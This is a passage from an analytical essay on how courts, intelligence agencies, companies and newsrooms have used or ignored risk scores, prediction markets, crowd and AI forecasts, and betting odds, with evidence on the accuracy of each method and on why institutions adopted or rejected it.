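| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | | 4 | 5 | 2 (no violence flag) |
| Rate at that score in the original data | | 31% | 48% | 2.5% |

The judge would see a 4, a 5 and no flag for violence. Had the police arrested the same man just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had two fewer points for age. His score for a new arrest would have dropped from 5 to 4, and the associated rate from 48% to 30%. Real risk presumably doesn't fall by that much overnight. The drop comes from the age cut-off and from converting 14 possible totals into six scores. That conversion also gives defendants with nine points and defendants with thirteen the same score of 6.

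Easier scoring was one reason for the rounding, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) "strictly" prohibits scoring by hand, because people make mistakes, and requires software. The simplicity now helps people who check the score more than those who produce it. The software's report must list the result for each of the nine factors, so a defence lawyer can still check the answer in a minute or two.

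### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Few studies check calibration, so the probabilities attached to the scores are harder to judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence on whether machine learning outperforms checklists as mixed. Machine learning can find combinations of factors that a checklist misses, but they suggest that it gains most from rich data such as images, audio and text, while a court usually has little more than the defendant's age, record, charges and perhaps a job history. In 2017, Jongbin Jung and colleagues built bail rules in the form of weighted checklists that a judge could apply mentally. These did about as well as random forests, a method that combines many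 decision trees, trained on all the available information. A very short checklist also did well in a comparison of seven instruments on 215 sex offenders released from a Canadian prison, which Harris describes in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*. It was one of the easiest to score and the best at predicting new sexual offences, with an AUC of 0.77, though it was not the best at predicting other crimes.

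The best-known result in favour of machine learning comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared a model with judges instead of a point score. They trained the model on New York bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. In the simulation, crime (mostly missed court dates) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The judges had put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges also outperformed them, as Goldberg's equations had outperformed the psychologists they imitated.

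That shows how much judges might gain from a good prediction, but not how much less a checklist would help them. The gain over judges is also partly in dispute. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made those errors was clearly an improvement, but whether it would be better to replace all their decisions depends on how one weighs jail against crime.

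Courts that chose the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants with a few whole-number points, over a more complex model probably gave up little accuracy, at least with the data courts usually hold. Their choice therefore doesn't show whether they valued legibility or accuracy more.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use in this field. Pennsylvania's parole board commissioned a random forest from the criminologist Richard Berk, and board members began to see its forecasts in 2013. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, report that 58% of the prisoners the board released reoffended within two years, against a projected 27% if it had released the people the model favoured. The board released roughly the same proportion of prisoners with the forecasts as without them, but Berk concluded that the mix of prisoners released had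 shifted and that rearrests had fallen. If he is right, a method that few outsiders could follow changed the board's decisions, which counts against the hypothesis, though it is a single case.

### COMPAS and the secret formula

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention opacity as a possible reason machine learning is so rare in this field. But many courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product whose owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), does not publish its formula. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to an ordinary weighted sum, so it may be no more complicated than the PSA, but outsiders still can't check an individual score. The output courts receive is legible, a number from 1 to 10 with a label of low, medium or high risk.

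Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score when neither he nor the judge knew how the software weighed the facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Rather than require the company behind COMPAS to disclose its method, the court limited how judges could use the score. They could consider it as long as it did not determine the sentence, and reports had to carry written warnings, including one that the method was secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

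Higher courts have also been cautious about requiring judges to explain their decisions. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial staff's recommendations for release up to 66% of the time. The federal appeals court agreed that the county's bail procedure was unconstitutional, but it would not make the judges explain each decision in writing, because that would have meant 50,000 opinions a year.

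In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS "biased against blacks", chiefly because Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. Defenders replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since similar proportions of high scorers went on to reoffend. Both findings can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that in each group a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. That means it wrongly flags 40% of the first group's 50 non-reoffenders but only 10% of the second group's 80. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, an imperfect tool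 cannot equalise every such measure of fairness, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Most studies of pretrial tools find that they predict about as well for different racial groups, but 3 of the 11 in one review found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour.

### Having a score and using it

Kentucky has required a risk assessment before trial since 2011. In 2013 its supreme court introduced the PSA and ordered judges to speed up the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges who wanted cash bail had to give written reasons, but some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". One prosecutor printed bumper stickers opposing the release of defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson, whose results Garrett and Monahan summarise, examined more than 1.5 million criminal cases from 2009 to 2016. Releases jumped after the 2011 law and again after the PSA was introduced,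 but each time judges drifted back to their old habits. By 2015 they were releasing a smaller share of defendants than before the 2011 law. Missed court dates had increased, and arrests before trial had not changed meaningfully.

New Jersey adopted the same score and got a very different result. Its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan think one reason may be that New Jersey gives judges a more structured framework for turning scores into decisions. The state also overhauled its money bail system as part of the same reform, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the score.

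Virginia uses a risk score in sentencing. When the state abolished parole in 1994, legislators feared the cost of fuller prisons and asked for a way to keep the least risky quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders out of prison. The resulting worksheet assigns points for age, sex and criminal record. It is public and easy to understand, and it separates lower-risk from higher-risk offenders fairly well. When the state's sentencing commission rechecked it in 2012, 12% of the drug offenders it had classed as low risk had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44% of the others.

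Judges can ignore the worksheet, and many do. Garrett and Monahan found that in the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave an alternative to prison, such as probation or a short jail term, to 42% of the 3,396 low-risk offenders and 23% of the 4,020 higher-risk ones. The difference may partly reflect what judges would have done without the worksheet, since they can see a defendant's age and record for themselves. The share of low-risk offenders given an alternative ranged from 7% to 85% across individual judges.

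Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 Virginia judges who handle felonies, and 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet. One paid it very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Training for new judges included two slides on it. Three-quarters of those who replied said more alternatives to prison would change how they sentenced, and judges in areas with more treatment programmes did use alternatives more often. Some of what looks like distrust of the score may be due to a shortage of alternatives to prison.

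Six in ten of the Virginia judges surveyed thought that judges would follow the risk worksheet more often if they had to write down a reason for rejecting it. Two-thirds opposed such a rule, and their comments suggest that the main reason was the paperwork. Federal parole examiners had accepted the same duty in the 1970s, but their board was then at risk of being abolished, and Virginia's judges faced no similar threat.

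Judges may also reject a score because they disagree with how it treats a factor such as age. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, another economist, found that Virginia judges tended to depart from the worksheet in favour of young defendants. The worksheet treats youth as a risk, which it statistically is, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter overall but longer for young people, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. In practice the tool had no measurable effect on reoffending. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score, and racial gaps were larger in the districts that relied on the worksheet most.

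Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had even less effect. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court staff and found that the judges mostly ignored the tool. Some didn't know it existed. The state's sentencing commission was legally required to adopt a risk tool, but during years of public hearings, activists, lawyers and academics persuaded it not to show judges the scores, which were the part they could have used. The final version only suggested that a judge order more information about defendants at either end of the risk scale. This was usually a report that could take 60 days and, in many counties, told the judge little that a conversation with the defendant wouldn't. Dislike of statistics doesn't explain the judges' behaviour, since most of them wanted more data when sentencing.

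### The trial in Dane County

These studies mostly compare judges before and after a change, or with one another, so other things could explain the differences. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment from 2017 to 2019. Clerks calculated the PSA for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. With the PSA, the judge saw a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations.

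| | Score withheld | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge more lenient | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher | 89 | 70 |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it, and seeing it raised that rate by less than six percentage points. The number of signature bonds did not change.

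It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and demanding bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the number of such mistakes equals the number of people who would have behaved if released, minus the number who were released and did behave. Because case numbers assigned people to the two groups more or less at random, the number who would have behaved is about the same in both. It therefore cancels out when the groups are compared, leaving only numbers that can be observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, on this measure, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

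Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble. The score may still rank people well, because the county used its own formula to turn scores into recommendations, and a low enough threshold for bail produces false alarms however good the ranking is. The early analysis of the trial also looked at only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes.

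In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study of whether experts should override a formula, and the evidence since then is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to pay attention to details that mattered, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

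Better predictions can also change decisions in unintended ways. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Those who saw a risk score predicted more accurately, but the score also changed how heavily they weighed risk against other aims. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid.

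### Scores as cover

In one national survey, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations of risk assessment tools. But a review of more than 1,500 cases in Chicago, which a journalist reported in 2016, found that judges had gone against the tool 85% of the time.

Esthappan's interviews may explain part of the gap. He spoke to 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of them. Many judges doubted the scores but used them anyway when they had little time or information. One said that the number was most useful when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file. Judges also chose which scores to follow. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tiny amount of crack, because it rested on a long criminal history. The same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried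 a gun with an extended magazine.

The scores also helped judges justify their decisions in public. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge saying that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. A judge who wanted to release someone over a victim's objections could point to the number. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," one judge told him. When the score was inconvenient, judges acknowledged it briefly and ruled the other way.

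Judges in one court had an informal rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that could put them in the next day's edition. A defendant who commits a crime after release can put a judge in the news, and the release looks worse if the defendant's risk score was high. But a low-risk defendant who stays in jail has no chance to show that the judge was wrong. A judge therefore risks much more by ignoring a high score than by ignoring a low one, even though many courts adopted these scores to keep low-risk people out of jail.

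## Crowd forecasts in intelligence agencies and companies

American intelligence agencies ran an internal forecasting market for ten years, but very few of their reports mentioned it. Thousands of their staff took part, and most of the evidence on the market's accuracy was favourable. The market's forecasts came without reasons, whereas written intelligence assessments set out their sources and assumptions at length. This is one of the few cases that can test whether institutions choose legible methods over more accurate ones, because the method that seemed more accurate was also the less legible one.

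### How a crowd produces a probability

A prediction market's price can be read as a probability. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. A trader who thinks the real chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract (0.7 × $1 − $0.60), so they have a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has a reason to sell. Traders who are often wrong run out of money and stop affecting the price.

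A market inside an office may have only a handful of traders on a question, and a buyer may find nobody to sell. The economist Robin Hanson devised a way round this, an automated trader that always quotes a price. If people have bought q₁ contracts on "yes" and q₂ on "no", the price of "yes" is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where b is a number that the operator chooses. Before anyone has traded, the price is 50%. With b set at 100, someone who buys 50 "yes" contracts pays about 28 points and moves the price to 62%. A larger b makes the price harder to move, but it also raises the most the operator can lose, which is b × ln 2, or about 69 points here.

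A prediction poll skips the trading. Participants state a probability, revise it when they like, and get a Brier score once the outcome is known. The difficult part is combining their answers. Suppose three forecasters say 80%, 70% and 60%, and the first has the best record and counts double. One method, close to what the winners of an American government tournament used, averages the logarithms of the odds:

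0.5 × ln(4) + 0.25 × ln(2.33) + 0.25 × ln(1.5) = 1.01

Log odds of 1.01 convert back to 73%. The method then multiplies the 1.01 by a number above one, say 1.5, which raises the answer to 82%. It does this because each forecaster probably has only part of the evidence. If three people each have a different reason to expect an event, someone who knew all three reasons would be more confident than any of them.

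The published figure in this example is higher than any of the three forecasters gave, and an official who asks for the argument behind it can't be given one. The official can inspect the arithmetic, but ministers and generals are not used to reading that sort of reasoning.

### Two decades of programmes

The first American attempt was the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded in the early 2000s. It was meant to let people trade on political and military developments in the Middle East. On 28 July 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked it at a press conference as a way of betting on terrorism. Sample screens on the project's website had mentioned an assassination and a missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

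The senators objected because somebody might profit from an attack, not because the market's prices were hard to follow. Nobody had any evidence about its accuracy. Commercial sites now offer similar markets without the government's help. CBS News' *Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations* (2026) reported that some bets on military operations were so well timed, and won so often, that analysts suspected insider trading.

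The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. The office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, launched it with IARPA, their research agency. Staff traded with points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, and about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a time and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate. The funding ran out in 2020. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that between 10 and 20 finished reports had cited the market in its lifetime.

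IARPA also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015, in which research teams competed to get the best forecasts out of prediction polls. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its volunteers to start from base rates and watch for common biases, put them into teams, and gave more weight to the answers of the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters. The agencies circulated the project's training module among analysts, but none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to put a poll's forecast into a finished report.

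These were two of about a dozen forecasting programmes that DARPA and IARPA launched between 2008 and 2018. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) mentions another that won credit for predicting protests in Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014. Nearly all had ended by 2021, some because they had run their course and others because they had lost support.

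The British government started later, opening a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. A year after the launch, *The Economist* reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. These figures don't show how many British assessments drew on the forecasts.

The last of the American platforms started outside government. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran it as Foretell, a University of Maryland laboratory took it over as INFER, and the research organisation RAND relaunched it in September 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) gave the goal as becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on "critical U.S. government policy questions", and RAND (2025) still stated that goal in May 2025. The platform had closed by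 August 2026, and the notice on its website gives no date or reason.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, but its archive remains. It lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which the initiative scored 298. The forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. The platform closed even though it had largely dealt with one possible problem with crowd forecasts, that they come without reasons.

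### How much better the crowds were

The accuracy of intelligence reports is hard to judge because they mostly use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. These words can also mislead the people who act on them. Ciocca and colleagues describe how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the military chiefs put the chance of success at 30%, but the report for President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took to be encouraging.

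To compare analysis reports with a prediction market, someone has to convert the reports' wording into probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, had five analysts who had not worked on the reports do this. Each analyst first gave a personal forecast on a question, then read the relevant reports and estimated the probability they implied. The market's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those estimates.

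David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, reanalysed the data in *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports* (2019). He found that the five analysts' estimates of what the reports meant were strongly correlated with their own opinions, so the study may have measured those opinions more than the content of the reports. Their personal forecasts were also as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports. If individual analysts could match the market, it is not clear that combining many people's forecasts explained its advantage over the reports. Mandel's analysis leaves the only direct comparison between the market and the reports in doubt, though it doesn't show that the reports were as good as the market.

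In *Are Markets More Accurate Than Polls?* (2019), Dana and colleagues had people trade on geopolitical events and state their own probability before each trade, so both methods drew on the same people. When combined well, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices, and combining them with the prices was more accurate than using prices alone. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov and colleagues found that who took part mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. A small group of forecasters with strong records beat a larger, less select group in both, while markets and polls did not differ significantly in accuracy. Markets with Hanson's automated trader were also more accurate than those in which people had to find someone to trade with, especially on questions that few people traded.

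The best-known claim about crowd forecasts is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. It comes from a 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, and Tetlock and Dan Gardner repeated it in *Superforecasting*. Ciocca and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Good Judgment Project, say without giving a number that people using only public sources outperformed analysts on the same questions. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found in 2022 that the evidence came from a comparison of the project's polls with the agencies' prediction market. The polls were more accurate, but the project's own market of public volunteers did only about as well as the analysts' market. Part of the 30% was therefore due to how the project combined its forecasts, and the figure does not compare superforecasters with individual analysts.

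It is still surprising that volunteers without access to secrets did as well as people with access. There is also good evidence that crowds are well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences. Still, it would be too strong to say that the agencies ignored a method known to be far better than theirs.

 

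The agencies had a method that was probably at least as accurate as their reports, but how much more accurate, if at all, was unclear then and still is.

### Why the reports didn't cite the market

Samotin and colleagues tried to find out by interviewing 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. Half had spent at least 12 years in government. The interviews took place between June 2021 and May 2022. The researchers sorted each person's answers among five possible explanations, which they had drawn from earlier work on technology, risk communication and bureaucracy. Each person's answers fit 1.8 explanations on average.

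| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 25) | Typical complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers couldn't act on a probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | Few people knew how accurate the forecasts had been |
| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
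| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The complaints about bureaucracy were partly that no agency was responsible for bringing new analytic tools to all the others, and one interviewee thought that only a legal requirement would change anything. Some also thought the market threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and recorded how accurate people's forecasts were. One interviewee could see why middle managers would be apprehensive, "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another thought it usually took a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks to make the agencies look for other sources.

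Many of those who mentioned lack of interest thought the forecasts answered the wrong questions. One said few important decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third said policymakers would rarely read the forecasts, even if they meant to. Most of this group thought it would be enough for one senior official with a budget to ask to see the crowd's number, even if the rest of the government kept its habits, because analysts would then have a reason to supply it.

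Analysts, as well as their readers, doubted the forecasts' accuracy. One analyst had no idea the forecasts were any good and had assumed the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no real job to do. The agencies had a legible record of almost 200,000 forecasts, but such a record does little to help a method if its potential users have never seen it.

The study has limits, some of which the researchers point out. They found most of the 25 interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own research contacts, and all of them already knew about the platforms, so they are not typical of intelligence staff. The interviews record what people believed had gone wrong, which may differ from what actually did. The main question was what would help new forecasting projects get past the research stage and become permanent, so interviewees may well have talked about budgets and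 sponsors even if they personally ignored the market for some other reason.

### What this does to the legibility hypothesis

Only two people mentioned lack of transparency, and one of them was mainly concerned that a trusted office should produce the forecasts. If institutions reject accurate methods because outsiders can't follow them, lack of transparency should have been one of the most common reasons given. This is the most direct evidence so far on why an institution declined a method, and it counts against that hypothesis.

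The 8% figure probably understates the problem. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which sounds like a complaint about transparency, but the study discusses it under lack of interest. When the researchers asked everyone what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were or what evidence they had used. Few analysts had tried to use the market's output, and people may not complain about a method's lack of transparency until they have to defend it.

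The legibility of the market's output could explain more. Policymakers don't normally receive intelligence as percentages, and one interviewee said that the market's forecasts were hard to cite in a way that met the rules for documenting a finished assessment. However, the 14 people who mentioned lack of interest do not necessarily all support this explanation, since a forecast can be irrelevant to a decision without being hard to read.

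Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' own standards, is a better guide to what people demanded at the time. It tells analysts to use structured techniques that reduce bias, consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly. Samotin and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts would help with all three. A numerical forecast with a scored record arguably expressed uncertainty more clearly than the word "likely" did, so analysts had little reason under the official rules to leave such forecasts out.

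Crowd forecasting leaves a record of errors, which seems to have discouraged some people from using it. The Army engineers adopted explicit rules because powerful opponents kept attacking their judgement, but intelligence analysts work in secret, and few outsiders can demand their Brier scores. For their managers, a method that makes errors easy to count has an obvious drawback and little benefit.

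Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This requirement resembles the rule that most of Virginia's judges opposed, and it drew similar objections. Opponents thought analysts would treat it as a formality, or resent it and stop taking the forecasts seriously.

### Markets inside companies

Companies can usually find out soon whether a forecast was right, and they don't have to deal with classified networks or objections from senators. In the 1990s Hewlett-Packard ran small markets in which employees traded on future sales of its products. The markets were more accurate than the official forecasts in six of the eight cases where the two could be compared. In 2005 Google opened an internal market where employees traded a play currency on questions such as whether a product would launch on time. They could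 exchange their winnings for raffle tickets for prizes.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). They expected problems because the markets had few traders and small prizes, and employees might have their own reasons to want a price to rise. Google's market was too optimistic about Google. Even so, the markets forecast more accurately than the companies' own experts at all three firms, with average squared error as much as 25% lower, and the biases generally shrank as traders gained experience. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also noted that businesses had been slow to use such markets in making decisions.

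Hanson has been trying to interest organisations in prediction markets since about 1990, when he ran one at the software company Xanadu. He explains their reluctance by arguing that managers say they want accurate forecasts but often care more about other things, such as loyalty, a united front and a good excuse. Suppose a manager has promised the board that a project will be ready in June. If it is late, the manager can say that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But if an internal market has put the chance of finishing on time at 15% since February, the manager loses that excuse, and the board may ask why it wasn't told. The manager who risks this embarrassment is often the one who could approve the market.

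Some of the intelligence officials gave almost the same account of middle managers in their agencies, which is firsthand evidence for Hanson's view. His view is difficult to test further, because few managers would admit to this motive and outsiders cannot tell whether a manager turned down a market for a good reason or a bad one.

Companies also have good reasons to avoid prediction markets. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, three experienced forecasters, reviewed company markets for the lending firm Upstart in 2021 and advised against setting one up. They were much surer that these markets fail to catch on than they were of the reasons, but they suspected that poor software, disruption to working relationships and the difficulty of writing informative questions all contributed. They also thought that academics had overstated the benefits.

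An accurate forecast can be useless if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss. On average, the precaution pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 5% ($1 million divided by $20 million). A better forecast that moves the estimate from 20% to 40% changes nothing, because the company should pay either way. If the precaution costs $6 million, the threshold is 30%, and the same forecast changes the decision. The official who thought the difference between 20% and 40% rarely matters was in effect saying that few foreign policy decisions have a threshold in between. Ciocca and colleagues think that some do, and give the example of a national security adviser who learns that the risk of war with China has risen from 10% to 20% and recommends moving forces or opening talks.

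Most platforms were not built around such thresholds. Their questions had to have clear answers within a reasonable time, but decisions often depend on other questions. Several interviewees wanted the National Security Council or analysts to choose some of the questions.

### AI forecasters

The cost of a crowd is now a much smaller obstacle than when these programmes started. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters matched professional human forecasters on the kinds of question used in forecasting competitions. These systems typically use one or more language models to search for news, break a question into parts and produce several forecasts, which they then combine.

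Two organisations have tested AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so that the systems could not rely on remembering what happened. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

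The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price it had been given, including the two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

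Metaculus, a forecasting site, has the more recent comparison because its professional forecasters answer new questions each season. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the site's results up to May, still described the professionals as well ahead of AI systems. Wilson (2026) gives the later scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The table shows how far the team of the best AI systems was behind the team of professionals, in points per question on the site's own scale.

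| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. Selection matters for crowds of AI systems too, since a team of all 274 systems scored 12 points below the professionals, much worse than a team of the best ten systems.

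Official use has not kept up with this, at least in public. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes National Security Agency plans to use AI to search data faster, not to estimate how likely events are. An agency that did use AI forecasts might well keep it secret. In May 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) still presented forecasting to analysts as an addition to their existing methods. Outside government, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts beside those of experts and a crowd, along with the AI systems' stated reasons.

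Cheaper forecasts would remove some of the obstacles the officials described. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In a Metaculus survey from late 2025, the makers of the 15 best AI systems reported spending about $1.40 a question. An analyst could therefore ask an AI forecaster the exact question a decision depends on, instead of looking for a similar one on a platform, and get written reasons with the answer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks these reasons matter more than further gains in accuracy, because decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it. The reasons may not describe how the system reached its number, but the same is true of reasons people give.

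Decision-makers often care most about conditional questions, such as how sanctions would change the risk of a war. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at these questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. A good record on ordinary questions also may not carry over to unusual subjects. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

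Lower costs do less to remove the obstacle that the most interviewees mentioned. An AI forecaster doesn't rank analysts against one another, which might make it less threatening than a market in which colleagues compete. But anyone could still check later whether its forecast or the analyst's was closer. Somebody would also still have to be responsible for the system, and a senior official would have to want its answers. Alexander, who is enthusiastic about AI forecasting, expects politicians to be hard to convince.

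## Betting odds and opinion polls

Newspapers reported on election betting long before reliable polls existed. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, describe organised markets in New York that took bets on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s. The city's newspapers named some of the bettors. Scientific opinion polls arrived in the 1930s and became the usual guide to elections. Since December 2025, CNN, CNBC and other large American news organisations have signed deals to show odds from the online exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket.

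Intelligence agencies made little use of a prediction market in which their own staff traded, but newsrooms have embraced markets that outside companies run. It is less clear whether the odds predict elections better than polls do, and the answer depends a good deal on how one turns a poll into a prediction.

### What each number means

An opinion poll measures what a sample of people say they intend to do. If 51% of 1,000 voters back a candidate, the margin of error is about 3 points, meaning about 95% of such samples would give a result within 3 points of the true figure. The margin on the candidate's lead is about twice as large, because a voter who switches sides moves the lead by two votes.

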